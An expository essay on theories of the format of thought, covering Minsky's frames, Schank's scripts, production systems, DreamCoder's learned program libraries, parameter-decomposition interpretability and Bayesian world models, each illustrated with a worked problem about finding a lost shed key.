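# What form thought takes: program libraries, probabilistic world models, internal logics and propositional attitudes

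## What a syntax of thought is, and the questions a theory of it must answer

A theory of the syntax of thought describes the parts of a mind's internal representations, how those parts combine, and the processes that operate on them. In linguistics, "syntax" refers to the rules by which words form phrases and sentences. Philosophers and cognitive scientists extended the term to thinking because thoughts also appear to have internal structure. The thought that the dog chased the cat, for example, seems to have the same parts as the thought that the cat chased the dog, arranged differently. Researchers disagree about what these parts are. They may be small programs, the variables of a probabilistic model of the world, or sentence-like formulas. Another tradition describes minds in terms of beliefs and desires, and its proponents disagree about whether these are items inside the mind or only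 a way of describing what the whole system does.

William of Ockham gave the first systematic treatment of a mental language around 1323, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea in 1975, arguing that the best psychology of his day already presupposed such a language. Few of the idea's defenders now expect thought to have the same structure in all minds. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, suppose that the structure varies between species and even between perception, action and reasoning within one mind. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1991), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, proposed a "rational psychology" that would study all possible minds and classify them, in part, by the kinds of constituents from which they build their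 mental states.

### Representation, content and format

A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of a person who sees a cab approaching in the street and steps aside or hails it. One popular explanation of this behavior is that some state in the person's head stands for the cab. A representation's content is what it stands for. Some contents are whole states of affairs, such as that a cab is approaching. These are propositions, and they can be true or false. Other contents, like that of the concept *dog*, are parts that can make up a proposition. A representation can also be wrong, as when a jay goes back to a spot where it has no food hidden, and an account of representation has to allow for such errors.

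Some clever behaviour may need no representation. A fielder could catch a ball by computing where it will land and running there. She could also run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, which doesn't require her to represent the landing point. So each claim that an ability depends on representations needs its own evidence.

A system can carry the same content in different ways. The physical state that carries the content is the vehicle (firing rates in a brain, voltages in a computer, ink on a map), and the way it carries the content is the format. Every format makes some information easy to extract and other information harder. The vision scientist David Marr illustrated this with numerals in *Vision* (1982). The strings 37, 100101 and XXXVII all stand for the same number, but the Arabic numeral makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary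 numeral how it breaks down into powers of two. It is therefore easy to see whether an Arabic numeral stands for a power of ten but harder to see whether it stands for a power of two, and the reverse is true of binary numerals. Multiplication is easy in both and very hard in Roman numerals.

In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) turn this observation into a definition of a format as the set of constraints on how a system can transform its vehicles. These constraints determine which parts can vary, what values each part can take, and how a change in one part limits or forces changes in others. They compare this to classifying a jointed toy figure by which limbs move, how far, and whether moving one leg also moves the other.

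To show why explanations need formats, they discuss the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's work on baboons. Female baboons keep track of a two-tiered hierarchy, with ranks between families and within each family, and they adjust when it changes. Camp hypothesizes that they represent it in something like a tree diagram. Moving one individual in the tree changes all her relations to the others at once. If the baboons instead stored a separate sentence for each pair ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z"), a female who rose from the bottom to the top of a line of thirty would require 29 revisions.

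The comparison slightly understates how easily sentences can be updated. A system that stored only the relations between neighbours in the ranking, plus a rule that whoever outranks X also outranks everyone below X, would need only a handful of changes for the same move. But it would have to run through a chain of inferences to work out how two people far apart in the ranking compare. A format's efficiency depends on the processes that use it, so it is hard to test a hypothesis about the format without also having one about the processes.

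Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani also warn against taking the names of formats too literally. Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot, form part of what researchers call a cognitive map. The tendency of these cells to activate one another mirrors the layout of the environment, but unlike neighbouring points on a paper map, neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places. There is evidence that the same system also represents "distances" between abstract concepts. Words such as "map", "sentence" and "program" are best read as shorthand for a set of parts and permitted operations.

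### Constituents, combination and processes that respond to form

A constituent is a part of a representation that keeps its identity when it appears in other representations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the thought that the candidate from Trenton has a toupee. Its constituents include *the candidate from Trenton* and *has a toupee*, but not *Trenton has*, although those words are adjacent. Pictures often lack constituents. Removing the word "red" from "a red dog" leaves "a dog", but the patch of a picture that shows the redness also shows the dog.

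Rules of combination determine which arrangements of constituents are well formed and what each arrangement amounts to. A system of representations is compositional when the meanings of the parts, together with their arrangement, fix the meaning of the whole. "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" have the same parts and different meanings, and the arrangement accounts for the difference. (Whoever can think the one can apparently also think the other, a regularity known as systematicity.)

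A representation can be compositional without containing logical connectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that maps and images also have parts whose arrangement matters, though nothing in them obviously corresponds to "not", "or" and "if", and the negation of a map is not a map. This is a problem for the view that all thought is map-like, because people plainly believe things of the form "if she does not sing, then either he will conduct or the concert is off". But a mind might still combine maps with logic by joining two whole maps with an "or", and so think that the layout is either this one or that one, though neither map contains an "or".

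Frege and Russell had already treated propositions as structured, so that what someone believes in believing that P and Q has the proposition that P as an element. Fodor made the stronger claim that the mental state itself has such parts. Intending that P and Q, for him, means having an internal sentence that contains a token of the same sentence one would have if one intended only that P. Much of the dispute over the syntax of thought depends on the fact that a mental state and its content can differ in structure. An observer may need a complex sentence to report what an agent believes, even if nothing inside the agent is correspondingly complex.

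Something must also act on the representations. In the classical picture, this is a mechanism that responds to their form. For example, a machine can get from "P and Q" to "P" by detaching whatever stands to the left of the "and". The same operation works on "M and N", although the machine has no access to what any of the letters mean. Good rules of this kind lead from truths only to truths. Fodor used this to explain how a physical thing can reason at all. Its operations follow syntax, but they also respect meaning because the rules were well designed or evolved to do so. His critics reply that meaning then seems to play no part in causing anything. When a woman intends to walk to the grocery store and ends up there rather than at the post office, it is natural to think that the content of her intention is part of the reason. Some critics therefore hold that mental computation is sometimes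 sensitive to meaning as well as form. Both sides can accept that there are structured symbols and uniform operations on them.

A mechanism can also conform to a rule without representing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicted the program's play well, but nothing in the program represented that advice. Fodor replied that his theory requires explicit representation only of what the machine consults as it works, such as positions on the board, and that rules can stay implicit in how it operates. This reply protects the theory, but an observer now has to find out what a system consults, which its moves alone may not reveal.

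### The level at which the question arises

Marr held that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, and he illustrated this with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds, because only addition meets the conditions that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and buying an item and returning it leaves the total at zero. The middle level is a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. The same algorithm can run on different hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same one as the register, and two engineers once built a machine out of wooden construction toys that ran the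 standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

The syntax of thought is a question about the middle of Marr's three levels. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so knowing one narrows the options at the others without settling them. A full account of the problems an agent solves would leave several formats possible, and so would a full wiring diagram for anyone who did not yet know what to look for in it. He put more trust in errors as evidence of which algorithm is in use, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information. He and Tomaso Poggio used such evidence to reject their first stereo vision algorithm as a model of the brain, but they did not change their theory of what stereo vision computes.

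Descriptions in terms of belief and desire are hard to place in this scheme. If beliefs are items that a system stores and consults, these descriptions belong in the middle with programs, models and formulas. They might equally belong at the top, as a statement of what the agent is doing and why it makes sense, in which case they do not compete with the other three.

### What a theory has to settle

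A theory of the syntax of thought must identify its units, the smallest pieces that carry content. These might be words of a mental language, subroutines, variables or whole beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most early accounts of a language of thought did not specify which symbols were atomic and which were derived.

How the units combine is a separate question, because the same units could form sentences, trees or networks of influence. Mandelbaum and colleagues ask which minds have operators such as "not" and "all", and whether structures can nest inside others of the same kind throughout a mind or only in a few parts of it.

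A theory must also specify what operates on the results. Rules of inference apply to formulas, an interpreter runs programs, and a probabilistic model needs a procedure for revising probabilities and comparing actions.

Most of an agent's information is uncertain, and a theory must explain how its thought represents that uncertainty. A formula is either in the store or absent from it, so degrees of confidence require something more, perhaps a number attached to each formula. In a probabilistic model, they are already part of the representation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the philosopher David Lewis, who restricted himself to belief and desire, allowed degrees of belief (credences) and degrees of desire (utilities). Randomness in the vehicle of a representation is different from represented uncertainty. Place cells influence one another only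 with certain probabilities, but it does not follow that the animal represents itself as unsure of where it is.

The same content can be a belief or a goal. An agent may believe that the shed is open or want it to be open, so something in the agent must distinguish the two. Philosophers often speak of a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold the same internal sentence. The boxes stand for roles. A sentence in the belief box serves as a premise for further reasoning, and one in the desire box combines with beliefs to bring about action. On another approach, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, beliefs and goals differ in the kind of content they have. Indicative content informs whatever part of the system receives it, imperative content gets the receiver to make something the case, and some representations do both at once.

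Most people would agree that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though almost none of them had mentally represented this before someone asked. Fodor set such tacit beliefs aside and applied his theory only to beliefs that play a causal part in thinking. A complete theory would still have to explain what a mind stores, how it finds what it needs, and what it constructs on demand. Memory for events seems to involve a good deal of construction. On the account that Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss, the brain stores the gist of a tenth birthday party in a compressed format and, at recall, fills in lost detail from other sources, including general knowledge of birthday parties, so one memory passes through more than one format. A theory must also explain where new concepts come from. If people learn concepts by forming and testing hypotheses, they need some vocabulary in which to form the first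 ones, but it is controversial whether concept learning works that way.

Finally, a theory must explain what makes the parts be about the world. Martínez shows that a representation cannot simply stand for whatever causes it. If it did, and a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both produced the same internal state, that state would mean "red, or white under a red lamp" and could never be mistaken. On the most popular repair, teleosemantics, a state represents what its biological function is to track, much as a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise. Many proponents add that something in the system must use the state. A tree's rings fail this test because they correlate with its age but nothing in the tree uses them. An account of format can leave this question open for a while, but anyone who claims to have found the part of an agent that stands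 for a particular thing must answer it, because a correlation between the two is not enough.

### Why agent foundations asks

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that tries to establish what agents are and what determines their goals. An essay by tsvibt (2023), a writer on the forum LessWrong, begins by asking what determines the effects a mind has on the world. The answer "all its neurons or transistors, plus its surroundings" is true but useless, like handing over a whole computer when asked where in it the addition happens. Looking for the element that determines a particular mind's effects requires some idea of what sort of element it would be, and tsvibt allows that some minds may have no such element. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a related project, a "thought logging" system that would use the algorithmic facts about an AI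 system to list its beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. Its builders would have to decide which internal facts make an entry on the list correct, and the answer depends on the format of the AI system's thought.

### The case of the shed key

We can compare the candidates on one small problem. An agent wants to open a shed. The key is in the drawer with probability 0.9 or in the coat with probability 0.1. The agent searches the drawer and finds nothing. When the key is in the drawer, a search misses it 5% of the time if the drawer is tidy and 50% of the time if the drawer is cluttered. When the key is in the coat, a search always finds it. Where does the agent look next?

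If a search of the drawer also never missed the key, the agent could reason that the key is in the drawer or the coat, that it is not in the drawer, and that it is therefore in the coat. But a search of the drawer can miss the key, so the agent has learned only that it looked there and found nothing. How strongly this suggests that the key is not in the drawer depends on the state of the drawer.

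A library of small programs would represent the case as a general routine for finding lost things, which takes the key and the two places as inputs and uses a subroutine to decide whether to repeat a failed search. A probabilistic world model would have one variable for where the key is and another for what the search found, linked by the miss rates, and a planner would use the model to compare possible next searches. An internal logic would contain formulas such as "the key is in the drawer or the key is in the coat" and "the search of the drawer found nothing", and rules for deriving new formulas from the shape of existing ones. A description in terms of belief and desire would attribute to the agent a desire to have the shed open and some degree of confidence that the key is in each place. It would predict that the agent looks wherever those attitudes make it most sensible to look, whether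 or not each attitude corresponds to something inside the agent.

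## Thought as a library of small programs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) that most theories of the mind started from units that were too small. He criticised behaviourist psychology and logic-based AI for treating knowledge as a collection of separate, simple fragments. He proposed larger units, each holding facts about a familiar kind of situation and instructions for using them. Scripts, production systems and learned libraries of code share this basic picture, in which a mind stores many small procedures, picks one that suits the occasion and fills in the details.

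### Frames

A frame is a stored structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as entering a living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels are fixed and hold whatever is always true of such situations. The lower levels have slots, which Minsky called terminals, with conditions on what can fill them. One slot might require a person and another an object of sufficient value. A slot can also hold a smaller frame. The frame for a room has slots for the walls, and a typical wall has its own frame with nine regions for windows, shelves or pictures.

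An agent first retrieves a frame, either because it expects the situation or has seen part of it. Someone about to open a door inside a house expects a room and can often tell which kind. The frame includes a test of whether it fits, and the agent's current goals determine which slots have to match. The agent then looks for what it needs to fill those slots and leaves the others at their default values. Minsky conjectured that people never store a frame with empty slots. Someone who hears that John kicked the ball will imagine a ball of some vague size and colour, though the sentence mentions neither.

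Related frames can share slots, which saves work when the situation changes. Minsky's example is a cube with decorated faces. A viewer who steps to the right loses sight of one face, keeps another in view and sees a third for the first time. The frames for the two views share their contents, so the viewer has to analyse only the new face, and nothing when stepping back.

An agent that has retrieved the frame for a chair may find four legs and a level surface but no back. For such mismatches, Minsky borrowed a design from Patrick Winston in which pointers connect similar frames and each pointer is labeled with the difference between them. The pointer labeled "too few backs" leads from the chair to a table or a bench. The agent can also keep the chair frame and explain the mismatch. Another object may be hiding a missing leg, or a strong central post may support the seat in place of four legs,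 and a chair that is much too small is probably a toy.

Minsky later suggested treating the slots as the questions a situation usually raises. He discussed a children's story from Eugene Charniak's work on language understanding, in which a girl is invited to a boy's birthday party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. The story doesn't contain the words "present" or "money", but most young readers understand that she can't pay for a present. A party frame would already include questions about what to give, whether the host will like it and where the money will come from. Minsky was unsure how often the world is regular enough for questions prepared in advance to work. He also admitted that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them.

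### Scripts and production systems

In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank observed that researchers who accepted the frames approach might disagree about what a frame was. He called his own version a script, meaning a standard sequence of actions in a familiar situation, described from one participant's point of view. For a restaurant customer, the scenes are entering, ordering, eating and leaving, and each action creates the conditions for the next. The script explains why a story that begins with John going into a restaurant can refer to "the waitress" without introducing her, and why readers assume that he sat down. Customers may order from a waiter or pick up their food at a counter, but both paths lead to eating and paying, the actions that define the script.

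*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) describes SAM, a program that used scripts for understanding. Bower (1979) presents script theory as a specific elaboration of Minsky's frames. According to the theory, each person acquires hundreds of scripts, which are routines for activities such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist.

Scripts don't help in an unfamiliar situation. Schank's example is a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Nobody has a script for this, so readers must understand it through general knowledge of how people pursue power. Schank proposed that people also use plans built from reusable parts. To get any object, an agent has to find it, go to it and take it, and each step can be done in several ways. If someone else controls the object, the agent may ask for it, bargain, steal it or use threats. The procedure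 for bargaining also works for other goals, such as buying votes. Schank expected that a very small number of goals and procedures could define the plans people use. Plans resemble programs more than scripts do, because the same routine can run on different objects.

Production systems make the choice of the next step explicit. Each rule has a condition and an action. The system compares the conditions with a working memory, which holds the agent's current perceptions and goals, then selects a matching rule and carries out its action. This usually changes the working memory, and the cycle starts again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Emil Post's 1943 work on rewriting strings of symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used it to model human problem solving. One of their examples was a thermostat with four rules. One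 rule turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the temperature is below 32 degrees. If the room is at 30 degrees and the furnace is off, both rules match, and the rules alone don't determine which one to apply.

The order of the rules can change the outcome completely. Sumers and colleagues give a system that divides by five, using strokes for numbers and a star to separate the quotient from the remainder:

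1. If a star stands before five strokes, replace them with one stroke followed by the star.
2. If there is a star, stop.
3. Otherwise, put a star at the front.

The system always applies the first matching rule on the list. Given eleven strokes, it inserts the star and applies the first rule twice. It stops with two strokes before the star and one after it, so the answer is 2 remainder 1. If we swap the first two rules, it stops right after inserting the star and gives 0 remainder 11.

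Larger systems need more than a fixed order. In Soar, a cognitive architecture, some rules propose and rank actions and others carry out the best one. If several actions tie, or none is available, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. It can also add new rules to its memory. Architectures of this kind have become less popular in AI over the last few decades. Sumers and colleagues say this is because such architectures work only in domains that logical predicates can describe, and because people have to write many of the rules in advance.

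### How a system can learn its own library

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes much of its own library. The system starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, such as examples of lists before and after some change, and has to find a program that solves each task. It repeats three steps. First, it searches for programs, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely to solve the task. It then looks for pieces that the successful programs share and adds the most useful ones to the library. Finally, it trains the network to predict from a task which routines will solve it. The 100 to 200 tasks in a typical run are too few to train such a network, so half of the training material comes from problems the system makes up by running random programs from its library.

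The system decides what to add by minimising a total length:

length of the library + length of all the programs written with it

Before the system is given a task, it assigns higher probabilities to programs that are shorter in its current language.

Suppose three programs share an 8-symbol routine, and each has 4 symbols of its own. Written out in full, they take 3 × 12 = 36 symbols. If the library stores the routine, its 8 symbols are written once, and each program needs only its own 4 plus 1 to call the routine. The total is 8 + 3 × 5 = 23. With only one program, the full version takes 12 symbols and the library version 13, so storing the routine doesn't help. With two programs, the library version is shorter, at 18 symbols against 24. The measure therefore favours routines that several programs can use, and storing a solution that will never be used again only lengthens the library.

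Shorter programs are also easier to find. With ten basic symbols, there are 10¹² strings of 12 symbols. Adding the routine as an eleventh symbol shortens the solution to 5 symbols, and there are only 161,051 strings of that length. But every addition to the library also adds an option at each step, and the neural network has to compensate by ruling out the unlikely ones.

Programs may share a pattern that isn't visible in the code as first written. One program might double every element of a list and another subtract one from every element, each written in a different way. DreamCoder searches equivalent versions of both programs for a common piece, in this case the operation of applying a function to every element. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the code in this example. Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that represents them all with about a million nodes, and the system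 can build it in minutes.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including text editing, drawing, building block towers and physics. In the list-processing domain, it learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and finally to sort, using each routine to build the next. The sorting program makes five calls to the learned library. Written in the original operations, it needs 32, and they estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. With ten minutes for each problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With the competition's larger computing allowance, it solved 84.3%, against 82.4% for the best competitor. It also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. To do so, it first built operations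 on vectors and a general inverse-square routine, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force.

Both kinds of learning contributed to these results. In drawing and tower building, DreamCoder solved nearly all of the problems it had not trained on, while none of the alternatives, which included versions without library learning and versions without the trained network, passed 60%. The experiments are good evidence that a system can acquire a useful library from a modest number of tasks, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because the researchers chose the tasks and supplied the initial operations. Much of DreamCoder's skill is also in the network, which is not in the form of a program, rather than in the library.

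### Choosing, making exceptions and combining

The larger a library is, the harder it is to find the right item. Minsky considered a memory of ten million frames, which could have around 10¹⁴ links between pairs. He didn't expect the links to use up human memory, since most pairs of frames are too different to be worth comparing. He worried more about missing links, because an agent may need a connection that it has never had reason to form. He proposed organising the memory like a road system, which doesn't need a separate road between every two houses. Most frames could connect to a typical example of their kind, which would connect to others further away.

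Schank's scripts have headers, which are words and circumstances that call them up. The word "restaurant" should call up the dining script in a story about hunger, but not in a report that someone delivered fuel oil to a restaurant. The system therefore has to partly understand the context before it can choose the script meant to help it understand that context. A trained network like DreamCoder's can ease this difficulty by guessing quickly from many small cues, but the theory then depends on a recognition process that it doesn't describe.

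Defaults are easy to override one at a time, but nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Defaults also don't indicate how often they hold. A party frame with hot dogs as the default meal is the same whether 95% of parties serve them or 55%.

Minsky noticed a related weakness in agents that fit frames inside one another. Such an agent will naturally behave as if it inferred "all A's are C's" from "all A's are B's" and "all B's are C's". The same procedure would lead it from "most A's are B's" and "most B's are C's" to "most A's are C's", which can be false even when both premises are true. Most jockeys are men and most men are too heavy to be jockeys, but it doesn't follow that most jockeys are too heavy. Minsky expected people to make this mistake. If they do, it counts against the view that they reason by valid rules alone, though mechanisms other than frames could produce the same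 error.

Several frames often apply at once, and their slots have to be connected correctly. At a birthday party, the party meal usually replaces lunch. Minsky remembered a child who was full after a party meal and asked when he would get his lunch. The child apparently knew what happens at parties and on ordinary days but hadn't linked the two. Moving through a room causes a similar problem, because the simple approach of passing the same instruction, such as "shift right", to the frames of all the objects in view doesn't work. When someone walks forward close to the left wall, the things on that wall shift a lot to one side, the front wall comes nearer and the right wall shifts slightly the other way.

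*The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture* is a speculative design from the online literature on agent foundations. To combine pieces of its knowledge, the agent copies them from a large "prop-room" onto a temporary "stage", in as much detail as its objective requires. Constraints between the pieces then narrow down whatever is uncertain, including the agent's own next action. The post's author doesn't strongly expect the design to work, but it suggests that when many frames have to fit together, the result looks more like a model of the situation than a series of program calls.

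### Whether frames are a separate format

Patrick Hayes argued in *The Logic of Frames* (1979) that frames are mostly first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", in another notation. The party frame becomes the statement that every birthday party has a host, a meal and a present for the host. Filling the meal slot with pizza amounts to asserting that the meal at this party is pizza, and a condition on that slot becomes the statement that the meal must be food.

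Defaults are harder to translate into first-order logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. But an agent that assumes by default that the meal is hot dogs drops that conclusion as soon as it sees pizza. Hayes thought that such reasoning requires a system to take account of what it knows, so that it assumes hot dogs only while it knows of nothing to the contrary.

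Frames also help with retrieval and control. Unlike a plain list of formulas, a frame keeps the facts about parties together, so that retrieving one makes the others available, and it includes advice about what to check next. On Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's definition, two notations with the same content are still different formats if a system can transform them in different ways. Hayes's argument is strong against the claim that frames can express facts that logic can't, but Minsky was mainly trying to explain the speed and apparent power of ordinary thinking, which depend on how a mind finds and uses what it knows.

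Another challenge involves a broader notion of frames. Richard Ngo, who writes on agent foundations, uses the term for partial ways of understanding the world that overlap, aren't simply true or false, and combine predictions with evaluations and recommendations for action. One reply to Ngo is that these frames are the hierarchical models of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its models when the predictions fail. General models, such as a model of the world as having gravity, guide how the brain interprets particular observations. According to this reply, even a recommendation to eat is a prediction about one's own actions, derived from a fixed expectation of not being hungry later.

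Ngo agreed that the two ideas are closely related but doubted they are the same. Someone stranded in a desert without food who "expects" not to be hungry in ten hours does not conclude that rescue is coming. An "expectation" that can't support such conclusions is better described as a goal. Ngo also questioned whether the theory can explain a sudden insight in a dark room, where a person's models change without new sensory input. Ngo's notion of a frame doesn't require slots or stored procedures, so the reply could be correct about his frames but not about Minsky's.

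### Small mechanisms in trained networks

Training might produce something like a library of routines in a neural network without anyone programming it in. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several language models solved simple arithmetic problems. They found a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that go with it. Together, these neurons explained most of the models' accuracy. This resembles a production system, except that all the matching rules contribute at once instead of one being chosen, and the model gives the answer with the most support.

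Later work has looked for mechanisms in a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by noting that most methods examine what becomes active in a network on particular inputs, and have not yet produced a standard way to divide the network itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms. If training stores the mechanisms in the parameters, it makes sense to look for them there. The first method to do so needed a lot of memory because each of its components was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that needs less memory because its components are much smaller.

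Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a small but complete language model with 67 million parameters. They split each of its main tables of parameters into a sum of very simple tables, each of which responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. A second network estimates which pieces matter for a given input. The training procedure favours decompositions in which few pieces matter at a time and the others can be removed, partly or wholly and in any combination, without much effect on the output. The method considers every combination because two pieces with opposite effects might cancel out. Removing both would then change nothing, but removing either alone would change the output, so the method counts both as important.

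The final decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 matter at any one position in a text. Many respond to recognisable categories of input. One pair, for example, detects the word "it" together with a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's parameters by hand, which changed its predictions about emotions in a predictable way. This is better evidence for the pieces' apparent functions than a correlation would be.

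The decomposition is far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces marked as having any importance, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. They also searched for harmful ways of removing the supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps, the output still somewhat resembled the original model's, with a divergence of 0.83, but after 160 steps the divergence was over 25. They argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but a failure this large suggests that some of the removed pieces matter in combination.

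The 2% figure needs some caution as evidence for a library, because the method assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs and rewards decompositions in which few pieces are active. The informative finding is how much of its performance the model keeps under that constraint. A simple table of numbers is also much simpler than a routine with slots. To show that a network has such a routine, researchers would have to find one mechanism that does the same job on different contents, as Schank's procedure for getting things does for any object.

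### The shed key as a "fetch" frame

The agent with the locked shed could use a "fetch" frame, which has a slot for the missing item and an ordered list of places to look. Here the item is the key, and the list is the drawer followed by the coat. The agent searches the first place, takes the item if it is there, and otherwise moves on to the next. The same frame would work for a pair of glasses or an umbrella with different entries in the slots, so an agent that often loses things benefits a lot from storing it once.

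After failing to find anything in the drawer, this agent looks in the coat, whether the drawer is tidy or cluttered. Nothing in the frame connects the state of the drawer with the reliability of the search. We could add a higher-priority rule to search a cluttered place a second time before moving on. This works well for an agent that was 90% sure of the drawer at the start, but it would mislead one that had thought the drawer only slightly more likely than the coat, since the failed search should then have made the coat the better choice.

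The list of places records which one is most likely, but not how much more likely it is than the others. More rules could cover more combinations of confidence and clutter, but each one would make the library longer. By DreamCoder's measure of length, a single routine that calculates where the key probably is would soon be shorter than all those rules.

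## Thought as a probabilistic model of the world used for planning

A probabilistic world model represents the ways the world might be, how likely each is, and what each action would probably lead to. An agent looking for a key can use one to calculate where the key probably is and what would happen if it searched one place or another. AI researchers and control engineers have long used such models, but the term "world model" has become ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of many kinds. Even a policy, which maps situations to actions, can count as containing an implicit model.

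### Hidden states, beliefs and plans

The standard precise version is the partially observable Markov decision process. The state of the world, s, includes everything that matters for what happens next. The agent cannot see the state and relies on observations. An observation model, P(o | s), gives the probability of observing o when the state is s. A transition model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the state becomes s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For the shed key, the state consists of the key's location, the condition of the drawer and where the agent is looking. The miss rates are part of the observation model.

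The agent's belief is a list with one probability, or credence, for each possible state. After each action and observation, the agent revises the list by Bayes' rule:

new belief in s′ = P(o | s′) × [sum over all s of P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s] ÷ P(o)

The sum in brackets gives the probability of each state before the agent takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by P(o | s′) gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

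To plan, the agent uses the model to predict what would follow from actions it has not taken. For each possible sequence of actions, it calculates the probability of every outcome, multiplies this by the outcome's utility (a number for how good the outcome is) and adds up the results. This total is the sequence's expected utility, and the agent chooses the sequence with the highest one. If later observations could change what it should do, it has to compare strategies that specify an action for each possible observation.

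Searching the drawer does not move a key that the search misses, so in the shed case only the observation model affects the update. The calculation runs as follows:

| | Tidy drawer | Cluttered drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Key in drawer and search misses it | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Key in coat, so drawer search finds nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total probability of finding nothing | 0.145 | 0.55 |
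| New belief that key is in drawer | 0.045 ÷ 0.145 = 0.31 | 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82 |
| New belief that key is in coat | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Chance that searching drawer again succeeds | 0.31 × 0.95 = 0.29 | 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 |
| Chance that searching coat succeeds | 0.69 | 0.18 |

If both searches take the same effort, the agent searches the coat next if the drawer is tidy, but searches the drawer again if it is cluttered. It would search the cluttered drawer a third time, because after two failures the drawer has a 35% chance of success and the coat 31%. After three failures, the coat is the better choice, at 47% against 26%. By the same calculation, with no extra rules, an agent that started out only 60% sure of the drawer should leave a cluttered one after a single failure.

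The numbers depend on the assumption that repeated searches miss independently. A 50% miss rate could mean that every search of a cluttered drawer has an even chance of finding the key. It could also mean that half the time the key has slipped behind the lining, where no search would find it. The first search has the same chance of success either way, but in the second case searching again is pointless. An agent unsure which is true should still go back to the cluttered drawer if it thinks a second search would have at least a 23% chance of finding the key, given that the key is there. To represent the problem properly, the model would need another hidden variable for where in the drawer the key is.

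The other parts of the model can change the decision too. If there is a one in five chance that a housemate moved the key from the drawer to the coat after the first search, the transition model lowers the agent's belief that the key is in the cluttered drawer from 0.82 to 0.65. Searching the coat is then slightly more likely to find the key than searching the drawer again, at 35% against 33%. In another case, the drawer is tidy but the coat is at the office. If opening the shed adds 10 to utility, searching the drawer subtracts 1 and fetching the coat subtracts 6, then searching the drawer again has an expected utility of 1.9 and fetching the coat has 0.9. The agent therefore goes back to the drawer, even though it thinks the key is probably in the coat.

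A model can also fail badly when the true state of the world is not among the states it includes. If the key is in the garden, the agent will find nothing in the coat, conclude with certainty that the key is in the drawer, and search the drawer forever. Updating and planning can also take a great deal of calculation. Ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places have about 10¹³ possible arrangements, and an exact update has to consider them all. An agent planning ten searches among five places has nearly ten million sequences to compare. A theory that attributes this kind of thinking to a real mind therefore also needs an account of the shortcuts that mind takes.

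### Predicting and planning

A system can have a model that predicts well without consulting it to choose actions. For example, a network trained to guess the next word might track a hidden state of the situation a text describes without ever comparing possible actions. An agent can also act well without consulting a model. One that had memorised "tidy drawer, try the coat" and "cluttered drawer, look again" would do the same thing as the planner in the original case. But if the coat were at the office, the planner would only need to change the effort it assigns to checking the coat, while the other agent would need a new entry in its list.

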